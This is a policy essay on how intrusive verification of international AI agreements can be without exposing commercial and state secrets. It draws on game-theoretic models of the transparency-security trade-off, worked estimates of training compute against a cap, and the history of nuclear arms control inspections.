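# How Intrusive AI Verification Can Be Without Exposing Commercial and State Secrets

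## What inspectors need to see and what owners want to keep secret

Verifying an AI agreement means finding out whether the parties keep its rules. A rule might cap the size of a training run, require safety tests before a release, or forbid models that specialize in military tasks. Governments want such checks because a state that holds back its own AI work while a rival continues in secret only weakens itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think states may refuse to cooperate unless they can check on one another. But nearly every check reveals more than compliance, and the extra information can include a company's most valuable property or a fact about a country's defenses.

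The inspected party is the state or company whose compliance is in question. The inspector is the person, body or device that checks compliance for the other parties. Nuclear arms control offers two models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a third party whose safeguards (accounting, monitoring and inspection) check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly. For AI, either model must also account for companies, because the government signs the agreement but a private firm often owns the data center. The government and the firm do not always have the same concerns about inspection.

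A state can check some things without the inspected party's permission or help by using its national technical means, which are its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellite images give the rough scale of a data center and that other sources may suggest which hardware is inside. But the same hardware can run almost any computation, so somebody has to look inside to tell whether the chips are training a forbidden model. Intrusiveness is how far a check reaches into places, records and systems that the owner would otherwise keep closed.

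Collateral information is anything an inspector learns beyond whether the party kept the rule. Inspectors learn some of it because records aren't written for them. Engineers keep a training log to find faults, and the one total an inspector wants is mixed in with thousands of entries unrelated to the rule. The more fundamental reason is that many of the rules are prohibitions, and it is far easier for a party to show that it has something than that it has nothing. Harack and colleagues describe a partial way around this. Chips are finite, so the more of them a state accounts for in permitted work, the fewer remain for a forbidden run. But this means an honest party has to reveal activities that nobody objects to. Political scientists call this conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets the transparency-security trade-off, and have built formal models of it.

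### What could be opened

Visiting a declared site confirms that it exists and roughly what it holds, but specialists disagree about how much else a visit reveals. Harack and colleagues say that a person walking through a data center sees the layout, hardware and cabling, which is what the inspector came to see. They do advise states to keep military equipment out of the same buildings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, warns that location or computing capacity alone can leak strategic information. These views are compatible, because the inside of a building may reveal little even if its location reveals a lot. If a military counts its chips as part of its strength, declaring its sites gives adversaries a list of targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the same risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their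 nuclear bases were. This is a fair reply for large commercial sites, which satellites find anyway, but a weaker one for a cluster protected mainly by its secret location.

Negotiators can agree on managed access rules, which let inspectors in but limit what they see by covering unrelated secrets, removing them or restricting the view of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that visits need no new technology, but they take a lot of labor and leave sites uninspected between visits.

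Inspectors count the chips to establish how much computing capacity a site has, and count again later to verify that none has moved somewhere undeclared. Owners want to keep secret the number of chips, how much they spent, and whose hardware they bought. Some checks can be done remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a test in which trusted servers at known locations time a chip's replies to confirm where it is, and classes the method as not invasive. Nobody enters the building, but the test still reveals the chip's location, which may be the one thing the owner wants to hide.

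Power and network records show how heavily chips were used and how that use varied over time. Tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors can report this remotely, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board stresses that they cannot verify what the chips computed. The secrets they expose are mostly commercial, such as when a training run started, how often it broke down, and how customer demand varies over a day. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more revealing device, a network tap on the link between a data center and the outside world that captures the traffic as raw evidence of how the owner used the chips. That traffic can include customers' requests. One remedy is a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the content of a record without revealing it, so the inspector can later detect any change.

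Training logs list chips, hours, number formats and utilization (the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieved). An inspector can use them to work out training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model, but they also show how good the owner's engineers are. Code proves which procedure ran, but it also exposes the training method, which a reader may be able to take away as an idea without copying a line. Data can prove that a developer left out prohibited material, such as certain biological sequences, but it exposes sources, licenses and individuals' private information. Developers are guarded about their data even with ordinary auditors. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), facts about where data came from can only originate with the developer and tend to be "sparsely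 reported".

Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and they are enough to run the model. An inspector who has them can test the model directly for dangerous abilities, but anyone who steals them has the product. Researchers have measured how much even far narrower access reveals. Baker and colleagues still want developers to declare their weights, data and code, because most rules on AI amount to running tests on those three. They propose doing this through confidential computing, which runs a program inside protected hardware that hides the data and certifies which program ran. They consider declarations of chip use far more sensitive than declarations of chip ownership, because only declarations of use contain an AI company's core property. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that present confidential computing would withstand every state-level attacker.

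Staff are the least predictable source of information. An interview can reveal a hidden project that appears in no record, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question a facility's personnel. Interviews matter most for rules on research, which needs relatively few chips and leaves little physical trace. But staff know about much more than the rule covers, so interviews can also expose information that inspectors do not need. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) expect employees to tell an inspector who works on site things they would not report through formal channels, including worries they have not raised with their managers. The inspected party can also keep awkward witnesses away, so Harack and colleagues would not rest a high-stakes agreement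 on interviews alone.

### Whose secrets they are, and how they get out

Commercial secrets are mainly training methods, customers and costs. A competitor who learns a method can skip the experiments behind it, and one who learns a company's costs knows how low that company can price. State secrets are military uses of AI, total computing capacity and vulnerabilities, meaning anything that helps an attacker, from a cluster's address to a flaw in its security. One record can hold both kinds of secret, as when a cloud provider's customer list includes the defense ministry.

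Harack and colleagues assume that a check that satisfies militaries and intelligence agencies will usually protect companies too. They are probably right about how strong the protection would be, but less right about which facts need it, because companies often advertise things that a military would hide. xAI's cluster in Memphis was publicly known to have reached 100,000 chips in July 2024, and Meta published how many chips it used for its Llama 3.1 model. Remedies also differ, since a company can sue an auditor who breaks a confidentiality agreement, while a state has little recourse against a rival's inspector who has gone home.

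The most obvious way for secrets to leak is through theft of files. An intruder who steals an inspector's login or breaks into an evaluator's network can get everything the inspector had access to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds the risk of sabotage, because someone with deep access may be able to alter a system as well as copy it. A visit can be safer than remote access against this kind of loss because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, an inspector who works on site, on the owner's machines, need not send credentials over the internet.

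The same visit makes the problem of memory worse, because inspectors overhear conversations and notice systems outside their task. They may remember explicit information, such as a company's research plan, and tacit knowledge, such as how its engineers approach a security problem. Searching inspectors as they leave will find neither. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods before an inspector may join a competitor, like the one-year bar on certain senior US bank examiners. They argue that with strong enough limits, an inspector could in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to leave for a rival at once. That argument works between companies, but not for an inspector who already works for the rival.

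Even if nobody commits misconduct, someone can infer a secret by combining two records that each look harmless. Neither locked rooms nor confidentiality agreements prevent this.

Finally, the inspecting body may publish the information it holds, pass it to member governments or be legally compelled to disclose it. After a data breach at Capital One, a US federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's forensic report. Charnock and colleagues cite the case as a warning to AI evaluators, whose notes may be subject to similar orders. Redaction and protective orders reduce this risk, as does ensuring that the inspector never holds the secret.

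### A cap on training compute

Suppose that an agreement forbids training any model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The European Union already uses a compute threshold, though it triggers extra duties instead of a ban. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carry systemic risk. Its guidelines let developers estimate training compute from either the hardware or the model's architecture, and developers must keep records of the method they use (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains how both methods work.

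The architecture route needs two numbers: the model's parameters (its weights, counted) and the tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four more. A model with 5 × 10^11 parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens therefore uses about

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

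The hardware route is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, their utilization and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100, a current-generation chip when the study appeared, reaches about 10^15 operations per second in the common 16-bit number format. Utilization usually falls between 20% and 60%. At 40% utilization, 20,000 of these chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second. Over 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days, that again makes 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

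Either total is 60% of the cap, so either route proves that this run complied if the records are true. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the architecture formula's result of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of only about 6%. But estimates by the two routes can differ by up to a factor of two, and doubling 6 × 10^25 would put the model over the cap. A party this close to the cap therefore needs good records, though rough ones could be enough for a party at a tenth of it.

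The two routes expose different information. An owner who reports parameters and tokens reveals nothing about the cluster, but does reveal the model's size, which a competitor could use to estimate what the model costs to run, and the ratio of 40 tokens per parameter, which is a central choice in the training method. An owner who reports the hardware figures reveals the engineers' efficiency, the minimum capacity the owner must have, and a total of about 42 million chip-hours, which anyone can multiply by a rental price to get the bill. The model remains obscure, because one with twice the parameters and half the tokens would give the same total. A company that has already announced its cluster might well prefer the hardware route, while a military that hides its cluster might prefer to report parameters and tokens.

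A careful inspector will want both estimates of training compute. Erben and colleagues recommend comparing them because a false figure is harder to sustain when it has to match a second one, but the comparison exposes both sets of the owner's secrets. Inspectors can also infer secrets they weren't shown. If an inspector learns the exact total compute from the hardware logs and the number of parameters from a leak, dividing the total by six times the number of parameters gives the number of training tokens.

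An owner could try to withhold some information, such as the utilization figure. If the inspector assumed 60%, the top of the usual range, the 20,000 chips would have performed 9 × 10^25 operations in 87 days, still under the cap. But chips run about twice as fast in an 8-bit format, which would raise the total to 1.8 × 10^26, over the cap. The inspector would then need to see either the number format or the utilization figure. How much an owner must disclose therefore depends partly on how close it comes to the cap.

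Neither route rules out a second run somewhere else. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats detecting hidden capacity as a separate problem, one that again requires counting chips across a whole country. For the declared run, the other parties need to know only that the total is below 10^26. A trusted intermediary, a third party that sees the secrets but passes on only an agreed finding, could report that. This would protect the secrets from everyone except the intermediary.

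Evidence on how intrusive such checks can be comes from formal models, the record of arms control treaties, case histories of inspections and leaks, and physical tests on warheads. Evidence on AI itself comes from measurements of what access reveals, expert rankings, prototypes, the access that companies and governments have already granted, and the texts of export and secrecy laws.

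## Formal models of the trade-off

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The low number is puzzling because two rivals that both limited their arms could often keep the same balance of power for less money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think fear of secret cheating is only part of the explanation, since a state that is limiting its arms can prove it by letting the other side inspect. They built a game-theoretic model to work out why states so often refuse inspections.

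### The players and their choices

In the game, two states, A and B, bargain repeatedly over a set of disputed issues. B may arm and A wants to prevent it, so in any deal A inspects B. In each period, A either offers B a settlement or takes costly action against it, which can be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of A's own. Coe and Vaynman treat these actions alike because each is costly and protects A's power. If A makes an offer, B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or refuses. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in arms.

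An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ in any one period, and everyone sees a success immediately. A may still detect a failed investment, with probability τ_c when B is closed and A has only its national technical means, and with a higher probability τ_o when B is open. A never gets a false alarm.

The game ends in conflict if A takes its costly action or B refuses an offer. B does best in a conflict if it has new arms. Without them, it does no better open than closed, and may do worse because inspectors may have learned where to strike. A's ranking of these outcomes is the reverse. The whole trade-off arises because openness can leave B worse off in a conflict.

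Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either tolerates this, arms in response or goes to war. B stays closed because openness would let A attack on better terms or offer B less, as Coe and Vaynman explain in their online appendix. B is not trying to hide its plans, since A already knows that B will arm. A state may therefore turn inspectors away even if it is not breaking the rule they are checking, which is how Coe and Vaynman interpret Iraq's obstruction before the 2003 war.

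### Two conditions for a deal

In a deal, B promises not to arm and A promises better settlements in return. If A detects an attempt, the deal ends and A punishes B. Let S be the surplus, meaning the value that a deal saves by sparing both sides the cost of arming or conflict. Let δ, a number below 1, be what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today. W_B(armed) is B's value from conflict once it has new arms, and P_B is what B can expect if A catches it. According to Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2, a deal in which B stays closed exists if and only if

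δ[λ + τ_c(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ[W_B(armed) − P_B] − k.

The right side is B's temptation, the expected benefit of an attempt minus its cost. The left side is the most A can threaten to take away, multiplied by the probability that the attempt comes to light, either because it succeeds (λ) or because it fails and A detects it (τ_c(1 − λ)).

Suppose, for illustration, that δ is 0.9, one attempt in nine succeeds, and each attempt costs 0.1. New arms are worth 3.9 more to B than getting caught. The deal saves B the 0.5 it would otherwise expect to spend on repeated attempts. The left side is then 0.05 + 0.4τ_c and the right side is 0.29, so B complies only if A's probability of detecting an attempt is at least 0.6. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement; here it is called the floor.

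Coe and Vaynman show in Corollary 1 that a closed deal will occur if and only if A's own monitoring is good enough relative to B's temptation. A closed deal is impossible if A's satellites and spies detect 30% of attempts, but if they detect 60%, A needs no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman use this result to explain the naval limits of the 1920s and the first US-Soviet missile limits, since intelligence services could count warships and missile silos from outside.

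Proposition 3 covers deals with inspections and has two conditions. The first is the same inequality with τ_o in place of τ_c. S and P_B may also change, because A may have learned enough from its inspectors to prefer conflict to milder punishments. The second condition is

1 + δW_A(open) − k + δ[λW_B(armed) + (1 − λ)V_B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

W_A(open) is A's value from conflict with an open B, and V_B is what B can expect without a deal. The 1 on the left is the value of the current period, and the right side is the total value the two states can share over the whole game. A can leave the deal by using what it has learned to attack, and B can leave by shutting the inspectors out and starting to arm. Each state must get at least as much from the deal as from leaving it, which is impossible if the values of leaving add up to more than the total they can share.

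Under Corollary 2, if openness does B no military harm, a deal always exists no matter how tempting cheating is, and the monitoring never has to be perfect. Even if B could arm quickly and A would respond slowly, a deal with good enough monitoring would leave A no worse off militarily than no deal and would save both sides money.

Corollary 3 adds the harm from openness back into the model. W_A(open) rises as B opens further, so at some level of openness the second condition fails. Coe and Vaynman call this ceiling on openness the security requirement. When A's own monitoring falls short, a deal with inspections exists only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling. With the invented floor of 0.6, if B can safely allow a detection probability of at most 0.5, no deal is possible, although both states want one. If a filter hides enough unrelated secrets to raise the ceiling to 0.7, any level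 of openness between 0.6 and 0.7 allows a deal. But if new arms become worth 4.5 more to B than getting caught, instead of 3.9, the floor rises to 0.75 and a deal is again impossible. This may be the model's most uncomfortable implication for AI, because a filter that was good enough for one generation of systems could fail for the next simply because the gain from cheating has grown.

The ceiling exists because A cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns. B may therefore refuse inspections even if it is willing to prove that it isn't arming. In the appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the game so that both states can arm and inspect, and find that a deal is impossible if the trade-off is too severe for either one. Between the United States and China, the state with more to lose from openness would therefore set the limit on how intrusive inspections could be.

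### What makes the trade-off severe

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the fissile material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants. Weapons work is small and quick, could happen at many military bases, and can pass for tests of ordinary explosives, so inspectors would have to look in many more places to have the same chance of catching it. A cap on very large training runs resembles the ban on production, while a ban on a line of AI research that needs few chips is closer to the ban on weapons work.

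The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe separate two influences on the trade-off, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their distinction to AI. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the banned use of a technology from the permitted one. Integration is how widely the technology is used, and so how many other secrets an inspector is likely to come across. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, poor distinguishability raises the floor and high integration lowers the ceiling.

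A technology can have one problem without the other. Civilian uranium enrichment looks much like the first stage of a weapons program, but an enrichment plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces, so many states tolerate intensive inspections. Biotechnology has both problems. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may be full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Daley places frontier computing between missile silos and biotechnology. A large training cluster is easy to find, but it may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs at once. The wording of the rule matters greatly, because a training run above a compute threshold can be identified from the number of chips and hours used, whereas a military model and a civilian one may differ only in their data and code.

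Harack and colleagues offer a more practical list of three factors that determine how severe the trade-off is. The first is sensitivity, or how much damage the exposed information could do. The second is specificity, since a check that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might involve no trade-off. The third is what the other side's unilateral monitoring already reveals, because an inspection cannot give away secrets the other side already has. They expect workable arrangements for most of the agreements they examine. The third factor suggests that the same inspection would give away less about a country whose press and companies already publish a lot.

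### Know-how that stays with the inspector

Coe and Vaynman count only one kind of harm from openness, a worse position in a war or an arms race. This fits a list of data center addresses well but a training method poorly, because a rival that copies the method gains even if it keeps the agreement forever and never attacks anyone. The game's payoffs don't include that gain. In principle, A could compensate the other side for its loss with a better settlement, since in the model it matters only that a surplus exists, not how the two sides divide it. But the compensation would go to a government, and the method may have belonged to a company.

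In the model, B can also undo its exposure by closing, after which its prospects in a conflict are those of a state that never opened. That is a reasonable simplification for troop positions, which go out of date. But a state cannot take back model weights or a training recipe once an inspector has taken them, although a recipe may lose value as the field advances. A developer's government would therefore have to judge the danger before the first visit, and its right to end inspections later would be worth much less than in the game.

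Two further simplifications probably make agreement look easier than it would be for AI. First, the model has no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state might be punished for a violation it did not commit. Power and network records that cannot show what chips computed seem likely to produce some false alarms. Second, the model assumes that restricting civilian activity costs nothing. Between the world wars, governments could have made limits on mechanized armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, but Coe and Vaynman say their model does not capture what this would have cost the economy. Governments would face a similar choice with AI, because a ban on all large data centers would be far easier to monitor than a ban on some of the programs that run in them.

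### Whether better analysis makes agreement easier

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to ease if a trusted intermediary does the inspecting, if the states are open societies, or if sensors improve. An intermediary helps only when both sides believe that it will report cheating and that the rival's spies haven't penetrated it. With better sensors, a state can see more from outside and needs fewer inspectors, but Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that technologies that improve monitoring do not always make arms control easier.

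Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, develops this point for an imagined agreement under which the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a set size. The same AI systems that search the resulting records for an undeclared run can also infer other things from them. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images and data on power use, hiring and publications, the reports might show how fast a country could mobilize its chips. The inspector can also store the data and analyze it again years later with better systems.

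Daley describes the result as a feedback loop. An inspected state that fears such inferences hands over less data, which leaves the inspector less certain about compliance. Better analysis recovers some of the lost certainty but makes it harder to predict what else the data will reveal. The inspected state then assumes the worst about every request, while the inspector asks for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement can point to the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard of proof, which takes still more access to meet. Daley concludes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement."

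Coe and Vaynman's model does not settle which way the effect of better analysis goes, because better analysis raises both the chance of detection from a given amount of access and the harm from that access. Suppose that each stream of data adds 0.1 to the detection probability and that B can safely release five streams, for a ceiling of 0.5. Analysis then improves, so that each stream adds 0.15. If B responds by releasing only three streams, the ceiling falls to 0.45. If it still releases four, the ceiling rises to 0.6, just enough to meet the floor in the earlier example. These numbers are also invented, and nobody has published real ones. Daley has identified a serious possibility, but it depends on harmful inferences growing faster than useful ones. Better analysis of satellite images that a state collects for itself may even remove the need for inspectors.

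To slow the loop, Daley proposes a design requirement called filterability. The system should keep the answer about compliance separate from all other information, both technically and institutionally, and the inspected party should be able to check what the inspector collected, kept and passed on. Designers would have to test whether information leaks when an inspector asks many questions in a row or combines the answers with other sources. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines one design that separates capturing evidence from evaluating it and controls what comes out. In Daley's view, no such system has been shown to hold up against a state.

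Others think that filtering could remove most of the trade-off. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that privacy-preserving computation, such as confidential computing, would let the United States and China check an AI treaty "without having to spill their secrets". Unlike a human inspector, a program can be written to retain no data, and both parties can examine its code line by line beforehand. In the model, W_A(open) would then hardly rise as detection improved, so by Corollary 2 a deal would exist however strong the temptation.

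Harack shares the UN Scientific Advisory Board's doubts about existing confidential computing and proposes a neutral, jointly overseen data center for the most sensitive checks. Daley accepts that a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, can limit what its own record gives away. They differ mainly over how much of the evidence would be filtered in this way. A program can establish that a declared run stayed under 10^26 FLOP, but ruling out a second cluster requires chip counts and site visits, which reveal information that no program can hide. Filtering therefore seems likely to allow considerably more intrusive checks of declared computing without exposing secrets, but to help much less in the search for undeclared sites.

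### Numbers that the models have to assume

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Monitoring produces findings at a rate of m per month, and cooperation can last only while

ξ/w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Here ξ measures the temptation to break out, and w is the number of months in which the other side can still respond. C − R is what a country gains from cooperating instead of racing, and η is the price of monitoring. With Gan's baseline values, deterrence needs 0.032 findings a month at the start, and the two countries would pay for up to 0.056. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program that starts later catches up sooner, and deterrence needs more findings a month. After 18.9 months, it needs more than the countries would pay for. Halving the price of monitoring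 delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the beginning.

These dates are less precise than they look. They rest on inputs that Gan calls illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The ceiling in this game is also purely financial, because Gan leaves out the harm that transparency could do to security. If inspections also exposed secrets, the countries might stop cooperating at a level of spending well below that ceiling.

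The calculation is more useful for showing how much the required monitoring depends on the risk a government will accept. At Gan's starting floor, monitoring catches only about 32% of breakouts in time. That deters a rational cheater, because the expected punishment cancels the expected gain, but a country that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, a government that wanted to hold that chance to 10% would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would accept. Coe and Vaynman's floor is also based on deterrence, so it may be lower than a defense ministry would accept. Daley makes the same point with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, in which the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt to tolerate.

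The models also cannot predict that states will reach an agreement that is open to them. In Coe and Vaynman's game, the outcome without a deal is always possible, and in Gan's, a race is always possible. Coe and Vaynman test their theory on historical negotiations, using documents that show how officials judged the trade-off at the time. This is better than inferring a mild trade-off from a treaty's existence, but it yields descriptions such as "mild" and "severe", which a negotiator cannot use to determine whether the ceiling for a particular data center is 0.5 or 0.7.

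Both sides in Coe and Vaynman's game also know every payoff, so A is unsure only whether B is secretly arming. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman gives more weight to uncertainty about how much an adversary wants to cheat, particularly when its domestic politics are changing. A state that was sure its rival would cheat may think a deal is worth the risk once it has doubts, but only with intrusive monitoring. If this is right, the demand for inspections could rise or fall with a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing, even if the technology and the secrets stayed the same.

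## How intrusive arms control inspection became, 1946 to 2026

Treaties record which inspections governments have been willing to accept, whereas the models contain only assumptions about this. But treaties alone overstate that willingness, because negotiations that broke down over inspections left no treaty, so the refusals are as informative as the agreements.

Some of the best-documented refusals of inspection are older than nuclear weapons. The naval limits of the 1920s worked without inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed them, since civilian factories could switch quickly to military production, and the great powers never agreed on such limits. The Treaty of Versailles had already imposed such inspections on a defeated Germany, and Coe and Vaynman find that both Britain and France thought they had been effective. Britain still refused to have inspectors at home.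 The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government that has fallen behind in AI could also turn inspectors away to hide its weakness.

### Three inspections or seven

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly, in its first resolution, set up a commission on atomic energy and asked it to propose safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), this was the first formal proposal for nuclear inspections, but it left open how far inspectors could go. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented that June, also left this open. The American report behind the plan had warned that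 inspection alone would not be an adequate safeguard if governments were otherwise free to develop atomic energy as they liked. The commission argued about where inspectors could go and what they could measure until 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power. It then stopped its work without having opened any sites to inspection.

American and Soviet officials recognized early that arms inspections could expose secrets. In a 1951 report, the CIA argued that more frequent and thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. It recommended limiting inspections, even though it saw no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance. In a 1959 disarmament proposal at the United Nations, the Soviet Union likewise accepted that inspections were necessary and would reveal information harmful to security.

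By early 1963, the main dispute in the talks on a complete nuclear test ban was over the number of inspections a year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three and Washington asked for seven, though the two governments also disagreed about procedures and wording. Inspectors would have visited the sites of suspicious tremors, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley adds that opponents of the ban were right that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. How much this mattered depended on assumptions about geology, digging and the other traces a cheat would leave, and the opponents picked the assumptions that made cheating look easiest.

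The treaty that the two countries signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. It left underground tests legal, so neither side had to admit inspectors. Negotiators on AI could similarly cap only training runs too large to hide and leave research on small clusters unrestricted. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty included on-site inspections, supported by a network of about 300 sensor stations. Most of the network operates today, but the treaty has never entered into force, so nobody can carry out the inspections.

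### Satellites and strategic points

In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles but did not reach an agreement. Eight years later, they agreed on something similar in SALT I, the first treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. SALT I stopped both countries from starting new launchers for land-based long-range missiles, and a companion treaty limited their missile defenses. Both treaties relied entirely on national technical means, such as satellites, for verification.

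No inspectors crossed a border under SALT, but the parties promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them, which was a real concession for a military. The insides of missile silos stayed closed, and negotiators dealt with warheads indirectly, through agreed rules for counting the missiles and launchers that carried them. An AI agreement could use similar counting rules, for instance by assigning every data center a computing capacity based on its power supply. Inspectors would not need to enter the building, but the rule would overcount the capacity of a data center whose racks were half empty.

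Civilian nuclear plants opened to inspectors sooner. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Inspectors check records, take samples, and install seals and cameras. In routine inspections they may go only to "strategic points" in a plant. The state and the agency choose these places in advance because measurements there are enough to account for the material. West Germany and other countries with nuclear industries wanted this limit to protect their commercial secrets. The rest of the plant was closed to inspectors, and in practice the rest of the country was too.

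Mayhew and colleagues suggest that safeguards came before inspections of weapons because civilian plants are less sensitive. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) complains that writers on AI often treat IAEA safeguards and inspections between rivals as one model. A data center that trains commercial models and also serves the defense ministry doesn't fit neatly into either category.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

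The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union with a full system of on-site inspections. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. These missiles were small and traveled on mobile launchers, which could move at night and avoid detection by satellites.

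In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile-related facilities. The Soviet Union refused, believing that the Americans would use them to study its other weapons. American officials had apparently found the proposal easier to support while they were sure the Soviets would refuse it. They then realized that they could not accept it either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections.

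When talks resumed in 1985, the Americans worked out narrower inspection rules. Inspectors would have access to only one missile factory on each side, and would monitor what left it. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, also made a long-range missile that the treaty permitted, so American engineers devised a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted one. The treaty also opened an agreed list of missile bases and support facilities to inspectors, along with the places where the missiles were destroyed. Other factories and bases stayed closed. The US government knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under these rules and accepted the risk.

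Soviet leaders changed their minds for a different reason. Coe and Vaynman cite memoirs and Politburo accounts in which the political leaders concluded that the military was mostly protecting its own waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the generals but would hardly change the balance of power. It is therefore difficult to say how much the sensor contributed, because it reduced what an inspection would expose at about the same time as a new Soviet leadership decided that it had less to lose from exposure. Either change might have failed without the other. For AI, this suggests that a government can badly misjudge the harm inspections would do if it relies only on the people who would be inspected.

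START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range missiles. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that they had first tried the methods on intermediate-range missiles, where less was at stake. START I had a 74-page inspection protocol, continuous monitoring of factories that made mobile missiles, and 28 short-notice inspections a year. Under the US State Department's *Inspection Protocol START Treaty*, each side gave the other the names, birthplaces and passport numbers of its proposed inspectors, and the other could object to any of them.

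Russia also accepted monitoring in return for money. In a program that began in 1993, it diluted highly enriched uranium from its weapons stocks and sold it as fuel for American power stations. American monitors could measure the material, read the documents and follow the process. Russia no longer wanted this uranium for weapons, which presumably made it easier to show.

After START I, the trend was uneven. A 2002 treaty capped each side at between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads but had no verification rules of its own because the parties expected to use START I's. New START, signed in 2010, brought back explicit rules but allowed only 18 inspections a year. Ten, called Type One, covered bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and eight covered sites with only non-deployed systems. According to NTI's *New START Treaty*, inspectors on a Type One visit could count the warheads on one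 missile instead of relying, as before, on a number assigned to each missile type. The host could cover each warhead, so inspectors saw how many there were but not what they looked like.

New START dropped the permanent monitors at the Votkinsk factory gate and instead required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left, so that American satellites could follow it. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each missile and bomber also carried a unique identifier.

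Whether New START was more intrusive than START I depends on how one counts inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* describes the new inspections as fewer but more far-reaching. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Admiral Mullen, then the top US military officer, as saying there were almost twice as many inspections per facility as before. START I's 28 inspections covered 70 sites in the former Soviet Union, or 0.4 per site. New START's 18 covered 35 Russian sites, or about 0.5 per site. That rate reaches 0.8, double START I's, only if each Type One visit counts as two of the old inspections, which is defensible because it gathered data that had previously taken two. Both sides used their inspection rights. The US State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* lists 14 American and 12 Russian inspections,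 with the rest of each side's 18 still available.

### After Iraq's hidden program

In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program while under IAEA safeguards. The agency had mostly checked declared material at declared plants, and Iraq had done its weapons work elsewhere. Baker thinks this near miss did more than anything else to strengthen nonproliferation inspections.

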